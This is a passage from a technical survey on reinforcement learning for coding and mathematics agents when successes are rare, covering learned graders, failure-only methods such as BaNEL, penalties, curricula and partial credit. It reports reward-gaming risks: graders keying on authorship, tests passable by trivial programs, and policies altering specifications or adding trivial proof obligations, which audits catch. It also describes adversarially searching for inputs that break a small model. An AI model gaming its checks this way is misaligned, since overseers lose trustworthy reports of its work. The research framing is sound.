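| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.113 | 0.728 | 0.145 |
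| Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 0.751 | 0.082 |

Claude's attempts were almost as useful for ranking as the policy's own, and a mixture of the two was better than either. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) had already reported that a mixture worked best, in a smaller experiment with 1,318 successes and an equal number of failures.

This is encouraging for weak policies, but mixing in attempts from a strong model could easily go wrong. If nearly all the positives come from the strong model and nearly all the negatives from the policy, the grader might learn to recognize which model wrote the attempt, much as a robot's success classifier can learn to recognize the lighting in a person's photographs. Including the strong model's failures makes authorship a less reliable signal of success, which encourages the grader to learn correctness instead.

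*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in graders trained only to predict success. The training data came mostly from people using a coding agent, and only 4% of the attempts had an outcome label, based on how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. One such grader beat random choice by 7.0 points when choosing among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did 8.1 points worse than random for Claude Opus 4.5.

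They then had another language model, o3, mark every attempt for 24 kinds of behaviour, such as insufficient testing, and trained the grader to predict both success and these marks. The new grader beat random choice for both models, by 3.9 and 2.6 points. A team could collect behaviour marks even for a policy that always fails. However, this experiment had few labels rather than few successes, and more than half of the labelled attempts succeeded.

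### Two graders that chose equally well

Shum and colleagues began their study because two early graders, equally good at choosing the best attempt, gave very different results as rewards:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Positives to negatives | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Source of attempts | Several models | Off-policy only |
| Source of tasks | Several collections | One collection |
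| Gain from choosing the best attempt | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Reinforcement learning | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |

Choosing the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, while reinforcement learning uses every score as a reward. Grader A scored the failure above the success in 24% of success–failure pairs, and grader B did so in 33%.

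Shum and colleagues also blame poor calibration. A grader is calibrated if 70% of the attempts it scores 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score. They argue that the average policy update would then be the same as with the true labels, but calibration doesn't guarantee this. It describes only the average over attempts with the same score, and an update also depends on which of those attempts are correct. For example, a grader that gives every attempt the policy's average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

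The comparison can't show which of B's faults caused the collapse. Scarce positives probably weren't the main reason for B's low AUC. In the later experiments, moving from 2:1 to 1:4 lowered AUC by at most 0.016, and using only Claude's attempts instead of a mixture lowered it by at most 0.026. Together, these drops are less than half the difference between A and B. Training a policy against the 1:8 grader, which ranked decently but was very poorly calibrated, would have been a good way to separate the two explanations, but Shum and colleagues didn't do this.

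Accuracy can also be a poor guide because it doesn't determine how much a reward model's scores vary across a policy's attempts. Razin and colleagues proved that, for this reason, a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a policy better. Low variance slows learning, however, so it wouldn't explain a collapse.

AUC can also be misleading. One of Wang and colleagues' graders, trained only on benchmark tasks, had a better-than-chance AUC of 0.59 on SWE-bench. But when picking from eight attempts, it chose a correct one 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. A pooled AUC, like the one for Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, can hide poor ranking within a task, so a team should measure both pooled AUC and within-task ranking.

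### The grader, the tests or both

For the main training experiment, Shum and colleagues used their finished grader to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had first learned from recorded attempts. The training method normalizes rewards within a group as GRPO does, with 16 attempts per task. When they combined the grader's score *r* with the tests, the reward was

$$\begin{cases} 1 + r & \text{if the attempt passes the tests} \\ r - 0.5 & \text{if it is unfinished} \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

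After about 100 steps, the policy solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified with the combined reward and 51.8% with tests alone. The grader alone gave faster progress at first but weaker results later. A difference of three points is only 15 tasks out of 500, so chance could explain much of it, but the combined reward also came first on four other tests:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
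|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and tests | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Grader alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Badly calibrated grader | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

In these evaluations, the grader alone was about as good a reward as the tests it had learned from. The badly calibrated grader was far worse, but it also had a lower AUC and had learned from only 5,000 attempts, all off-policy and from one collection of tasks.

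The advantage of the combined reward would mostly disappear if success were very rare. As with HERO, the hybrid reward for mathematics, only the grader's score counts when every attempt in a group fails. At a success rate of 0.1%, every attempt would fail in 98% of groups of 16, leaving aside unfinished attempts. Before training, Shum and colleagues removed problems that were too difficult, so their results provide little evidence about such groups.

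### A grader that learned to reject everything

The grader in *SWE-RM* learned by predicting the label of each example, which preserves a ranking even when positives are scarce. Reinforcement learning can be much more sensitive to this scarcity. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a grader for mathematics that writes a critique of a solution, ends with "True" or "False", and earns a reward whenever this verdict is right. When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the grader quickly drifted towards answering "False" every time.

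The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. If a share *p* of the solutions is correct, a grader that always answers "False" earns an average reward of 1 − *p*. One that actually distinguishes right from wrong earns

$$p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{FPR}),$$

which is higher only if *p* · TPR is greater than (1 − *p*) · FPR. In other words, more than half of the solutions it accepts must be correct. With 25% positives, its true positive rate has to be more than three times its false positive rate. With 0.1% positives, it has to be 999 times as high.

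A grader with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5% would pass this test at 25% positives, where its average reward would be 0.84, compared with 0.75 for constant rejection. At 1% positives, its average reward would be only 0.95, compared with 0.99, so training would favour the useless strategy of rejecting everything. A rise in probability from 1% to 20% can be informative, but with a right-or-wrong reward, "False" is the better answer in both cases.

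Yang and colleagues solved the problem by sampling equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The average reward then equals (1 + *J*)/2, where *J* is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so any grader with a positive *J* does better than constant rejection. The balanced training also produced a more useful grader. When a version with 1.5 billion parameters weighted the votes of 16 solutions per problem, overall accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 55.5% before the reinforcement learning and 55.7% for a simple majority vote. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) and *CoVerRL* (2026) also balance their graders' training data this way.

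Balancing has a drawback if the policy rarely succeeds. It treats rejecting a correct solution and accepting a wrong one as equally bad, although accepting wrong ones does more harm when nearly every attempt is wrong. Yang and colleagues had their grader write 16 critiques of each solution and used the share of "True" verdicts as the score. With a score like this, a team could compensate by accepting only solutions with a very high share.

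### From one in eight to one in a thousand

Successes were far more common in these experiments than they are in the hard case. Among 25,000 training attempts, a ratio of 1:8 means about 2,800 successes, and a ratio of 1:1,000 means 25. By the 1/√*n*₊ rule, the error would be about ten times as large with 25 successes as with 2,800. To collect 2,800 successes at a success rate of 0.1%, a team would need 2.8 million attempts, each of which might take up to 100 rounds of editing and running code.

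The successes in these data sets are also more varied than a weak policy's would be. Shum and colleagues used models that solved half or more of the test tasks, so their positives probably covered many kinds of fault. If a policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, most of its successes may come from a few easy tasks, and a grader could learn to recognize those tasks instead of correct work. To prevent this, the team would have to balance successes and failures within each task, not just overall, and it can't do that for a task the policy has never solved.

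## Generative models trained on failures alone

A team may have no successes at all and no way to produce the ranking of failures that T-REX requires. Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025) proposed *BaNEL* (Bayesian Negative Evidence Learning) for this case. A trusted checker labels each attempt, and each check may be expensive, as when a laboratory has to test a candidate drug. The method aims to raise the success rate with as few checks as possible, even if this takes a lot of computation.

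### Rejecting what resembles past failures

The policy is a generative model, so it assigns a probability to any attempt it could make. BaNEL trains a second generative model on the failures and compares the two probabilities:

1. The policy makes a batch of attempts, and the checker finds that they all fail.
2. The second model, called the failure model, trains on that batch until it gives those attempts a high probability.
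3. The policy proposes new attempts. BaNEL rejects an attempt *x* if

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{\phi(x)} < \tau,$$

where π(*x*) is its probability under the original policy, φ(*x*) is its probability under the failure model and τ is a threshold.

4. The checker labels the attempts that remain. If they all fail, they become the training data for the next failure model.
5. The process repeats, and each round adds a new rejected region to the earlier ones.

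Applying every old filter to every new attempt would be slow. Lee and colleagues therefore retrain the policy in each round to imitate the attempts that passed the filter.

Suppose the task is to write an addition problem that a small language model gets wrong, and the failed attempts so far are mostly short, ordinary sums. The table uses invented probabilities, given per million attempts, and a threshold of 1.

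| Proposed attempt | Policy | Failure model | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47+32= | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | Rejected |
| 99999+1= | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | Kept |
| 4+=7 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | Kept |

The last attempt has the highest ratio even though it isn't a valid sum. A high ratio means only that an attempt is unlike the recorded failures, so the checker still has to test whether it succeeds. The harm is limited because the policy writes the last attempt only once for every 20 times it writes the second sum.

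With unlimited data, the failure model would match the policy's distribution with the successes removed. The ratio would then be infinite for a success and just under 1 for any failure. A small batch is not enough to learn this difference. At a success rate of 0.04%, about 90% of batches of 250 attempts contain no success, so the labels in the early rounds add almost no information. The failure model learns what those particular attempts have in common, so the method effectively searches for novelty. The labels matter more once successes become common, because a filter trained without labels would learn to reject successes too.

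Lee and colleagues also derived how a filter changes the success rate. If it rejects a share *R* of all attempts and a share *s* of the successes, the success rate *p* becomes

$$p' = p\,\frac{1-s}{1-R}.$$

A filter that rejects half of all attempts but only 10% of successes raises the success rate among the remaining attempts by a factor of 1.8. If it rejects 60% of successes instead, that rate falls by a fifth. A filter that rejects a fraction *R* of all attempts can raise the rate by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *R*), which it reaches only if it rejects no successes.

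### Finding sums that a model gets wrong

Lee and colleagues tested this on the addition task. The target was a small transformer trained to add numbers of up to ten digits. The policy, another small transformer, had learned to write addition problems, and it succeeded when it wrote a valid problem that the target answered incorrectly. It initially succeeded 0.04% of the time. Lee and colleagues trained it for 30 rounds of 250 attempts, or 7,500 checks in all, and discarded every success so that it could learn only from failures.

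The experiments compared BaNEL with two methods that reward novelty. A count-based bonus estimates how often similar attempts have already appeared. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, and treats large copying errors as a sign of an unfamiliar attempt. The table gives the best success rate reached, over five runs. In the last column, problems with leading zeros no longer counted as valid.

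| Method | Mean | Median | Mean without leading zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.04% | – | 0.04% |
| Count-based bonus | 0.058% | 0.06% | 0.056% |
| RND | 0.084% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| BaNEL | 11.1% | 4.9% | 2.9% |

The mean improvement with BaNEL was 278-fold. The results varied widely between runs, and the median improvement was about 120-fold.

BaNEL found two weaknesses in the target. The target often failed when a number began with zeros, as in 006509+602096. The policy had never seen leading zeros in its original training. The target also failed on sums with long chains of carrying, such as 99999999+9. Lee and colleagues wrote a simple script to exploit each weakness, and both scripts made the target answer incorrectly more than 99% of the time. This is perhaps the most useful result, because a person could understand the patterns and exploit them far more reliably than the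 policy did. Without leading zeros, the mean improvement was still 73-fold.

In *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems*, Lee and Fanti (2025) report that more computation improved BaNEL's results without any extra checks. In the version without leading zeros, BaNEL did about as well as the novelty methods when its failure model trained only briefly, and much better when it trained for longer. The novelty methods can't use extra training in this way. With RND, for example, further training shrinks the copying error on new and familiar attempts alike.

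The filtering formula doesn't explain most of the 278-fold gain, however. The filter rejected only about 8 of every 258 proposed attempts, so even perfect filtering over the 29 rounds that used a filter could have raised the success rate by a factor of at most 2.5. The rest must have come from the retraining step, in which the policy imitated a few hundred unusual failures and began to produce other unusual problems. The filter probably still guided this process, since a poorly trained failure model gave little benefit.

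The reported success rates are also the highest reached during training, and the rate tends to fall afterwards. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to the filter rejecting more successes as they become common and to errors building up during retraining. A team that has never seen a success can't tell when to stop training. Each estimate in the table used 60,000 attempts, eight times the entire training budget.

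### Handwritten digits and school mathematics

In a second experiment, a model trained on images of handwritten zeros had to produce a six. An attempt succeeded only if it exactly matched one of 50,000 target images. Lee and colleagues calculated the success rate from the model's probabilities. BaNEL raised it from 8 × 10⁻²⁶ to an average of 1.1 × 10⁻²¹, a 13,500-fold improvement, compared with 135-fold for RND. After training with BaNEL, more of the images looked like zeros with part of the right side missing, a step towards a six. Even so, the model would need about 10²¹ attempts to produce one success.

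The third experiment used school mathematics. The policy was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning to 53% accuracy on GSM8K. Lee and colleagues chose six problems that the policy solved between 0.01% and 0.3% of the time, and ran BaNEL separately on each with up to 7,680 checks. BaNEL reached a higher success rate than RND on four problems, matched it on another with about a sixth of the checks, and did worse on the last.

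On one problem, Lee and colleagues found that making the base policy's choices more random didn't help by itself. The success rates were 0.05% and 0.06%, both within the margin of error for the unchanged policy. Because BaNEL was run separately on each problem, the results don't show whether anything it learned on one would carry over to another.

None of these experiments shows BaNEL finding a first success that repeated sampling would have missed. In the addition task, 7,500 attempts by the untrained policy would include at least one success 95% of the time. Even the hardest of the six mathematics problems might have a success rate of 0.01%, and at that rate 7,680 attempts would include at least one success 54% of the time. With the handwritten digits, both repeated sampling and the improved policy would fail. BaNEL would be most valuable on tasks between these extremes, where repeated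 sampling would fail but the improved policy would succeed.

### Where a penalty moves the probability

A simpler way to learn from failures is to lower their probability directly. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by training language models on 7,500 MATH problems, with one version learning only from correct attempts and another only from incorrect ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

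| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Penalizing errors worked nearly as well as GRPO for a single attempt, and it preserved the variety that helps over many attempts. But the policy could already produce plenty of correct answers to replace the penalized ones, since it solved 63% of MATH test problems on one attempt and nearly all of them within 256.

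To see why this matters, consider how a penalty changes the model's raw scores, called logits, which it converts into probabilities. If the model gives an incorrect answer *y*, the changes are proportional to

$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} -(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ \pi_v & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhu and colleagues derived this rule for single tokens, but it is easier to follow with whole answers. Every other answer's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the answers that the model already favours gain the most. Suppose there are two wrong answers, A and B, and one correct answer, C. One penalty with a step size of 1 has the following effect:

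| Answer | Before | After penalizing A | After penalizing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 90% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| B (wrong) | 9.9% | 11.8% | 1.8% |
| C (correct) | 0.1% | 0.108% | 0.044% |

Penalizing the model for A moves nearly all the lost probability to B. Penalizing it for B raises the probability of A and cuts that of the correct answer by more than half. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets worse as the penalized answer becomes less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole sequences.

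These effects nearly cancel on average. If each failure receives a penalty of 1, the expected update is

$$-\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = -\nabla(1-p) = \nabla p,$$

the same as if each success received a reward of 1. (The differences that Zhu and colleagues measured must therefore come from practical details, such as limited batches and several updates per batch.) When *p* is close to zero, ∇*p* usually is too, and the update is mostly noise that depends on which failures the policy happened to sample.

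In the handwritten-digit task, Lee and colleagues found that training only on penalties made the model collapse. Zhu and colleagues found that even a capable policy trained this way lost accuracy after hundreds of steps. A small reward for correct attempts prevented the loss, but the policy must produce some correct attempts to receive it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine what a model already knows and don't introduce entirely new behaviour. The published version of their paper adds a Llama model to the experiments, which had covered only Qwen models.

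*Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) penalizes a wrong attempt more when the model was more confident in it. This gives GRPO a signal even when every attempt in a group fails, which happened in nearly 45% of groups of 16 early in one training run. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B reached 56.6% accuracy with this method, compared with 54.1% with ordinary GRPO, and the gains were larger on hard problems.

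However, the method subtracts the group's average reward, so it reinforces the less confident failures in an all-fail group. There is no evidence that those attempts are better. The method encourages variety, which is useful if a correct answer is among the plausible alternatives, but it can't identify it.

### Graders that can only reject

Many graders are one-sided, in that their rejections are more trustworthy than their acceptances. The researchers behind *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* measured how one-sided several graders were on attempts by Qwen3-4B:

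| Task and grader | Rejected attempts that were wrong | Accepted attempts that were wrong | Wrong attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO (programming), public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles), format and range rules | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics), the model itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

On TACO, almost two-thirds of the programs that passed the tests were wrong, so rewarding them would mostly reward errors. The rule for labelling proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2 treats a proof as correct if no check confirms a flaw. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) instead treats accepted attempts as unlabelled and trains only on the rejected ones. If *c* of the *G* attempts in a group pass the grader, the loss for each rejected attempt *y* is

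$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where π_ref is the policy before training. The last factor weakens the penalty as an attempt becomes less likely than it was at the start. With the researchers' setting of β = 0.1, the penalty halves once the attempt is about 59,000 times less likely. Over a response of a thousand tokens, that is a drop of only about 1% per token.

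The factor *c*/*G* sets the penalty to zero when the grader rejects the whole group. Rejections alone don't show where the lost probability should go, and the researchers wanted to avoid pushing the policy from one kind of failure to another. In a test with Qwen3-8B, average pass@16 across five benchmarks was 52.1% with this factor and 49.4% without it, compared with 48.3% with GRPO and 44.9% before training.

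NOPO therefore doesn't learn from failures alone the way BaNEL does. At a success rate of 0.1%, a grader that accepted only correct attempts would reject every attempt in 98% of groups of 16, and NOPO would ignore those groups. A grader that also accepted some wrong attempts would let NOPO use more groups, but the accepted attempts might all be wrong.

Still, NOPO helped with some problems that the base policy almost never solved. The researchers gave the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B 512 attempts at each of 239 CodeContests problems. The trained version solved 40 problems on which the untrained one failed every time, and failed on only two that the untrained one solved. A policy that fails 512 times in a row probably has a success rate below 0.6%. Some of the 40 could be due to luck, but luck alone would have made the two counts similar.

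The policy had trained on these problems, using only their public tests. The researchers don't show whether the 40 new solutions came from penalties on these problems or from what the policy learned on easier ones. Performance also improved on new problems from CodeForces, another programming benchmark, where pass@16 rose from 22.9% to 32.1%.

The improvement also came with lower single-attempt accuracy. On CodeContests, NOPO solved 26.9% of problems on one attempt, while GRPO solved 37.2%. Long training with penalties can also make a policy's outputs too random, so the researchers used the last version saved before this happened.

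A one-sided grader also has to catch enough errors. On OlympiadBench, where each model graded its own attempts and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with the smaller model and trailed it by 0.5 points with the larger one.

### When failures look like successes

Lee and Fanti argue that learning from failures is possible because failures aren't arbitrary and contain patterns that successes lack. In the filtering formula, the filter must therefore reject a smaller share of successes than of all attempts. Direct penalties depend on the same condition, whether they come from an exact checker or a one-sided grader. If a penalized feature is just as common in correct attempts as in failed ones, the penalty makes correct attempts less likely too.

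Guessing a random six-digit code has no such pattern. After 7,500 different wrong guesses, 992,500 codes remain, so the chance that the next guess is right has risen by less than 1%. A larger failure model or longer training can't improve on this, because the wrong codes contain no other information about the right one.

A long calculation can be worse. Suppose a policy uses the right method in 90% of its attempts but nearly always makes a small slip, at a different point each time. The other 10% use a method that can't work. Most failures then share the right method, and a failure model trained on a small batch will learn that method more thoroughly than the rare wrong one. If the filter rejects 80 of every 100 attempts, and all 80 use the right method, only 10 of the remaining 20 use it. The share of attempts using the right method drops from 90% to 50%, so the success rate falls by 44%.

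A direct penalty has a similar problem because it applies to every step of a failed attempt, including the correct ones. The factor 1 − π_y gives some protection, since the penalty lowers the logit of a step the model takes with 99% probability only a fiftieth as much as that of a step it takes with 50% probability. But if the model is unsure of a correct step, repeated failures later in the calculation can train it to avoid that step.

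## Easier tasks and partial credit when every attempt fails

If a policy fails every attempt at a task, a team can reward it for related things it can already do, either by adding easier tasks to the training set or by giving partial credit for incomplete attempts, hoping that it will eventually succeed at the original task. Researchers have tested both approaches with trusted checkers, which separates the effects of rare success from those of grading errors.

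### A search task with no successes

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a star-shaped network with ten branches, each of length ten. Given a list of the connections, the model had to write out the path from the centre to the end of a specified branch. It never succeeded. Choosing the branch can't have been the only difficulty, because a model that followed branches reliably but chose among them at random would be right one time in ten.

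A variant of GRPO received no learning signal, as expected. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three methods designed to learn more from scarce rewards.

VinePPO gives each step of an attempt its own score:

$$\hat A_{\text{step}} = V(\text{after the step}) - V(\text{before the step})$$

Here *V* is the share of fresh continuations from that point that reach the right answer, estimated from three continuations. If none succeeds, both values are zero, so the denser reward provides no more signal than the original one.

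Rewarding Progress takes the continuations from a second policy, called a prover. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that already solved about 65% and 85% of the networks. With these provers, 50% to 60% of the step scores were nonzero, but the policy still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the policy for the scores to be useful.

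The last method, Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, encourages variety by optimizing for at least one success among several attempts. Its formula penalizes failures very heavily when failure is almost certain, which also drove the policy to repeat itself. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base policy stopped the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

All these methods worked on a smaller network with three branches of length three, which the base policy solved about 20% of the time. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods, so the original code might do somewhat better. But no version of VinePPO can produce a score when every continuation fails.

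### Which easier networks helped

What worked was mixing easier networks into the training data in equal proportion, with no change to the algorithm:

| Easier networks added | Learned the hard task? | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of length 5 | Yes | Searched the branches |
| 2 branches of length 5 | No | Often tried only two branches, then answered |
| 5 branches of length 2 | No | Looked the answer up in the list, without backtracking |
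| All three kinds | Yes | Learned every kind in the mixture |

In the two failed mixtures, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the policy solved only the easy half. Each of those easy networks can be solved with a shortcut that doesn't work on the hard one. The five-by-five network is small enough for the policy to solve occasionally, but it still requires following a branch to its end, going back and trying another. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that once the policy has such skills, it searches among them instead of among individual words, which makes a first success on the hard network far more likely.

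A result from their prover experiments supports this. The weaker prover had trained only on five-by-five networks but still solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. The stronger prover had trained on both sizes and solved about 85%. Most of the improvement from zero therefore required no reward from the hard task.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer that has to move through a graph one step at a time. If enough training examples need only a few steps, the model learns a strategy that extends to longer chains. As the share of these examples goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible.

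The harm from tasks that are too easy has a parallel in mathematics. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on one problem at a time and examining which of its internal features grew stronger. Problems the model always solved strengthened features for giving a quick final answer, while problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for intermediate steps such as expanding and substituting.

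### Easy mathematics problems that got in the way

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, got the opposite result from mixing. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 mathematics problems, each of which it had failed 128 times in a row, and then repeated the training with easy problems added. In the main comparison, the model already solved the easy problems about 30% of the time. The table shows results on the hard training problems and on the AIME 2025 competition.

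| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

Training with the easy problems improved the model's performance on the competition but reduced it on the hard problems. When trained with even easier problems, which it solved about 60% of the time, the model solved still fewer of the hard problems.

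Dilution could explain part of this. If every run had the same number of steps, hard problems would make up all of the training in the first run, half in the second and a fifth in the third. But dilution alone should only slow progress. Qu and colleagues found that performance on the hard problems levelled off when they added easy ones, while it kept rising without them.

They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems where it already gets reward, which hinders learning on the rest. By a rough calculation, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 94% of the time for a problem with a 30% success rate, but at most 4.5% of the time at the hard problems' average success rate of 0.6%. The easy problems therefore supply more than 20 times as many updates at the start, and these updates change the same parameters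 that the hard problems depend on.

To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained on just one hard problem and one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably. They report in one place that a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly and in another that it slowed learning, but it clearly did less harm than the unrelated one. The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

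Qu and colleagues also found that encouraging variety did not make more hard problems solvable, whether they rewarded randomness in the model's word choices or optimized pass@*k* directly.

### Why easier tasks helped in one case and hurt in the other

The comparisons had different baselines. In the graph task, training on the hard networks alone achieved nothing, so adding easier ones couldn't make the result worse. Qu and colleagues' policy had a small success rate on its hard problems, despite the 128 failures, and training on those problems alone raised that rate to 13.6%. Adding easy problems was therefore compared with a method that already worked.

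This explains why mixing could do harm in mathematics, but not why it helped in the graph task. A more convincing explanation for the difference is that one procedure solves star networks of every size, while two mathematics problems may share no method. Also, a language model that already solves 48% of AIME problems has most of the general skills that easy problems could teach.

An experiment on programming fits this explanation. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based their puzzles on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. The target puzzles required a program that accepts any tape containing a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these in 128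 attempts.

Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on the target family. One intermediate family involved matching colour patterns, and the other involved reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. The model mastered the target family almost completely after training on pattern matching, but its success rate stayed low after training on number comparison.

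An easier version of the same problem should be an even safer choice than a related problem. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems in formats that are easier to answer, using problems that a model had failed 64 times and on which ordinary GRPO made little or no progress. Accuracy rose, and after fine-tuning on the successful attempts, the gains carried over to the original open-ended versions. A drawback of multiple choice is that with four options, a quarter of blind guesses become positive examples.

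*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) tests the idea that starting with easy tasks wastes the variety a model still has early in training. In one run that switched from medium to easier problems, performance on medium and hard problems levelled off after the switch and sometimes fell slightly. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that, with the same total computation, 128 attempts per problem steadily reduced the share of hard problems with no success, while 8 attempts concentrated the gains on fewer problems. Teams that must mix tasks can therefore limit the interference by making more attempts at each problem.

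### Rewarding the share of tests passed

If no suitable easier task exists, a checker that runs many tests can still score some failed attempts higher than others. Rewarding code for the share of tests it passes is now common. *ZGCM-1* (2026), for example, describes an open model trained this way.

Sun and colleagues tested this reward on the tape puzzles. Training with an all-or-nothing reward alone did not improve the model. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the final model solved the entire family.

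One likely reason that removing the partial credit helps is that partial credit also reinforces near misses. If one program in a group of 16 passes every test, five pass 90% and ten pass 50%, GRPO gives the correct program an advantage of +1.69 and each near miss +1.20, so the near misses' advantages add up to about 3.5 times the correct program's. With an all-or-nothing reward, the correct program gets +3.87 and every other program gets −0.26. Partial credit helps the policy reach occasional success, but after that it can slow further improvement.

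Each training step included 768 attempts. Even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 successes over the 450 steps, enough to begin reinforcing the right approach.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking" and treat it as the discovery of a new strategy. The model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving all the test puzzles, in a language it had never seen, which supports the claim that it gained a new ability. The curve alone doesn't show this, because steady reinforcement of rare successes produces the same shape. Under the formula that Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO with a perfect checker, a policy that starts with a 0.01% success rate stays below 1% for about 82% of the time it takes to reach 99%.

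The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model from a different family, with the pattern-matching puzzles, and with programs that simulate bouncing balls. In one of these runs, performance collapsed as training continued. Two attempts to shorten the wait had drawbacks. Putting old successes back into later groups made the rise start sooner but slowed the final improvement, and showing the model which tests had failed made training less stable.

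Partial credit was not enough to solve a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed them all. Tests of this kind may be easy to pass without getting any closer to a solution. For example, if a puzzle asks which tapes to accept, a program that rejects every tape passes every test whose right answer is "reject".

### Partial credit from a program verifier

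*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases partial credit on the output of a program verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. The verifier splits the proof into many smaller claims, called proof obligations, and reports which ones it couldn't prove. The policy writes the program and the annotations that help the verifier in up to 20 turns.

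Suppose an instance has *N*_c obligations of type *c*, and the verifier fails to prove *e*_c of them. The partial credit is

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\,N_c - e_c)}{N_c},$$

where the weight *w*_c reflects how much each type matters. For example, a program might have two obligations about its final result, with a weight of 1, and four about safe memory access, with a weight of 0.5. If one of each is unproved, the score is (0.5 + 0.375)/1.5, or 0.58. A fully verified program gets a bonus of 2, so it always scores far above a partial proof.

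Ma and colleagues fix the obligations before the attempt starts, since otherwise the policy could earn credit by adding trivial claims and proving them. If all obligations had equal weight, a program that proved nothing about its result could score about as well as one that proved the result for a simple case. A separate audit penalizes programs that change the specification or assume what they should prove. Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size.

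With a 35-billion-parameter model, partial credit made a large difference on one of two tasks in a benchmark called DafnyBench:

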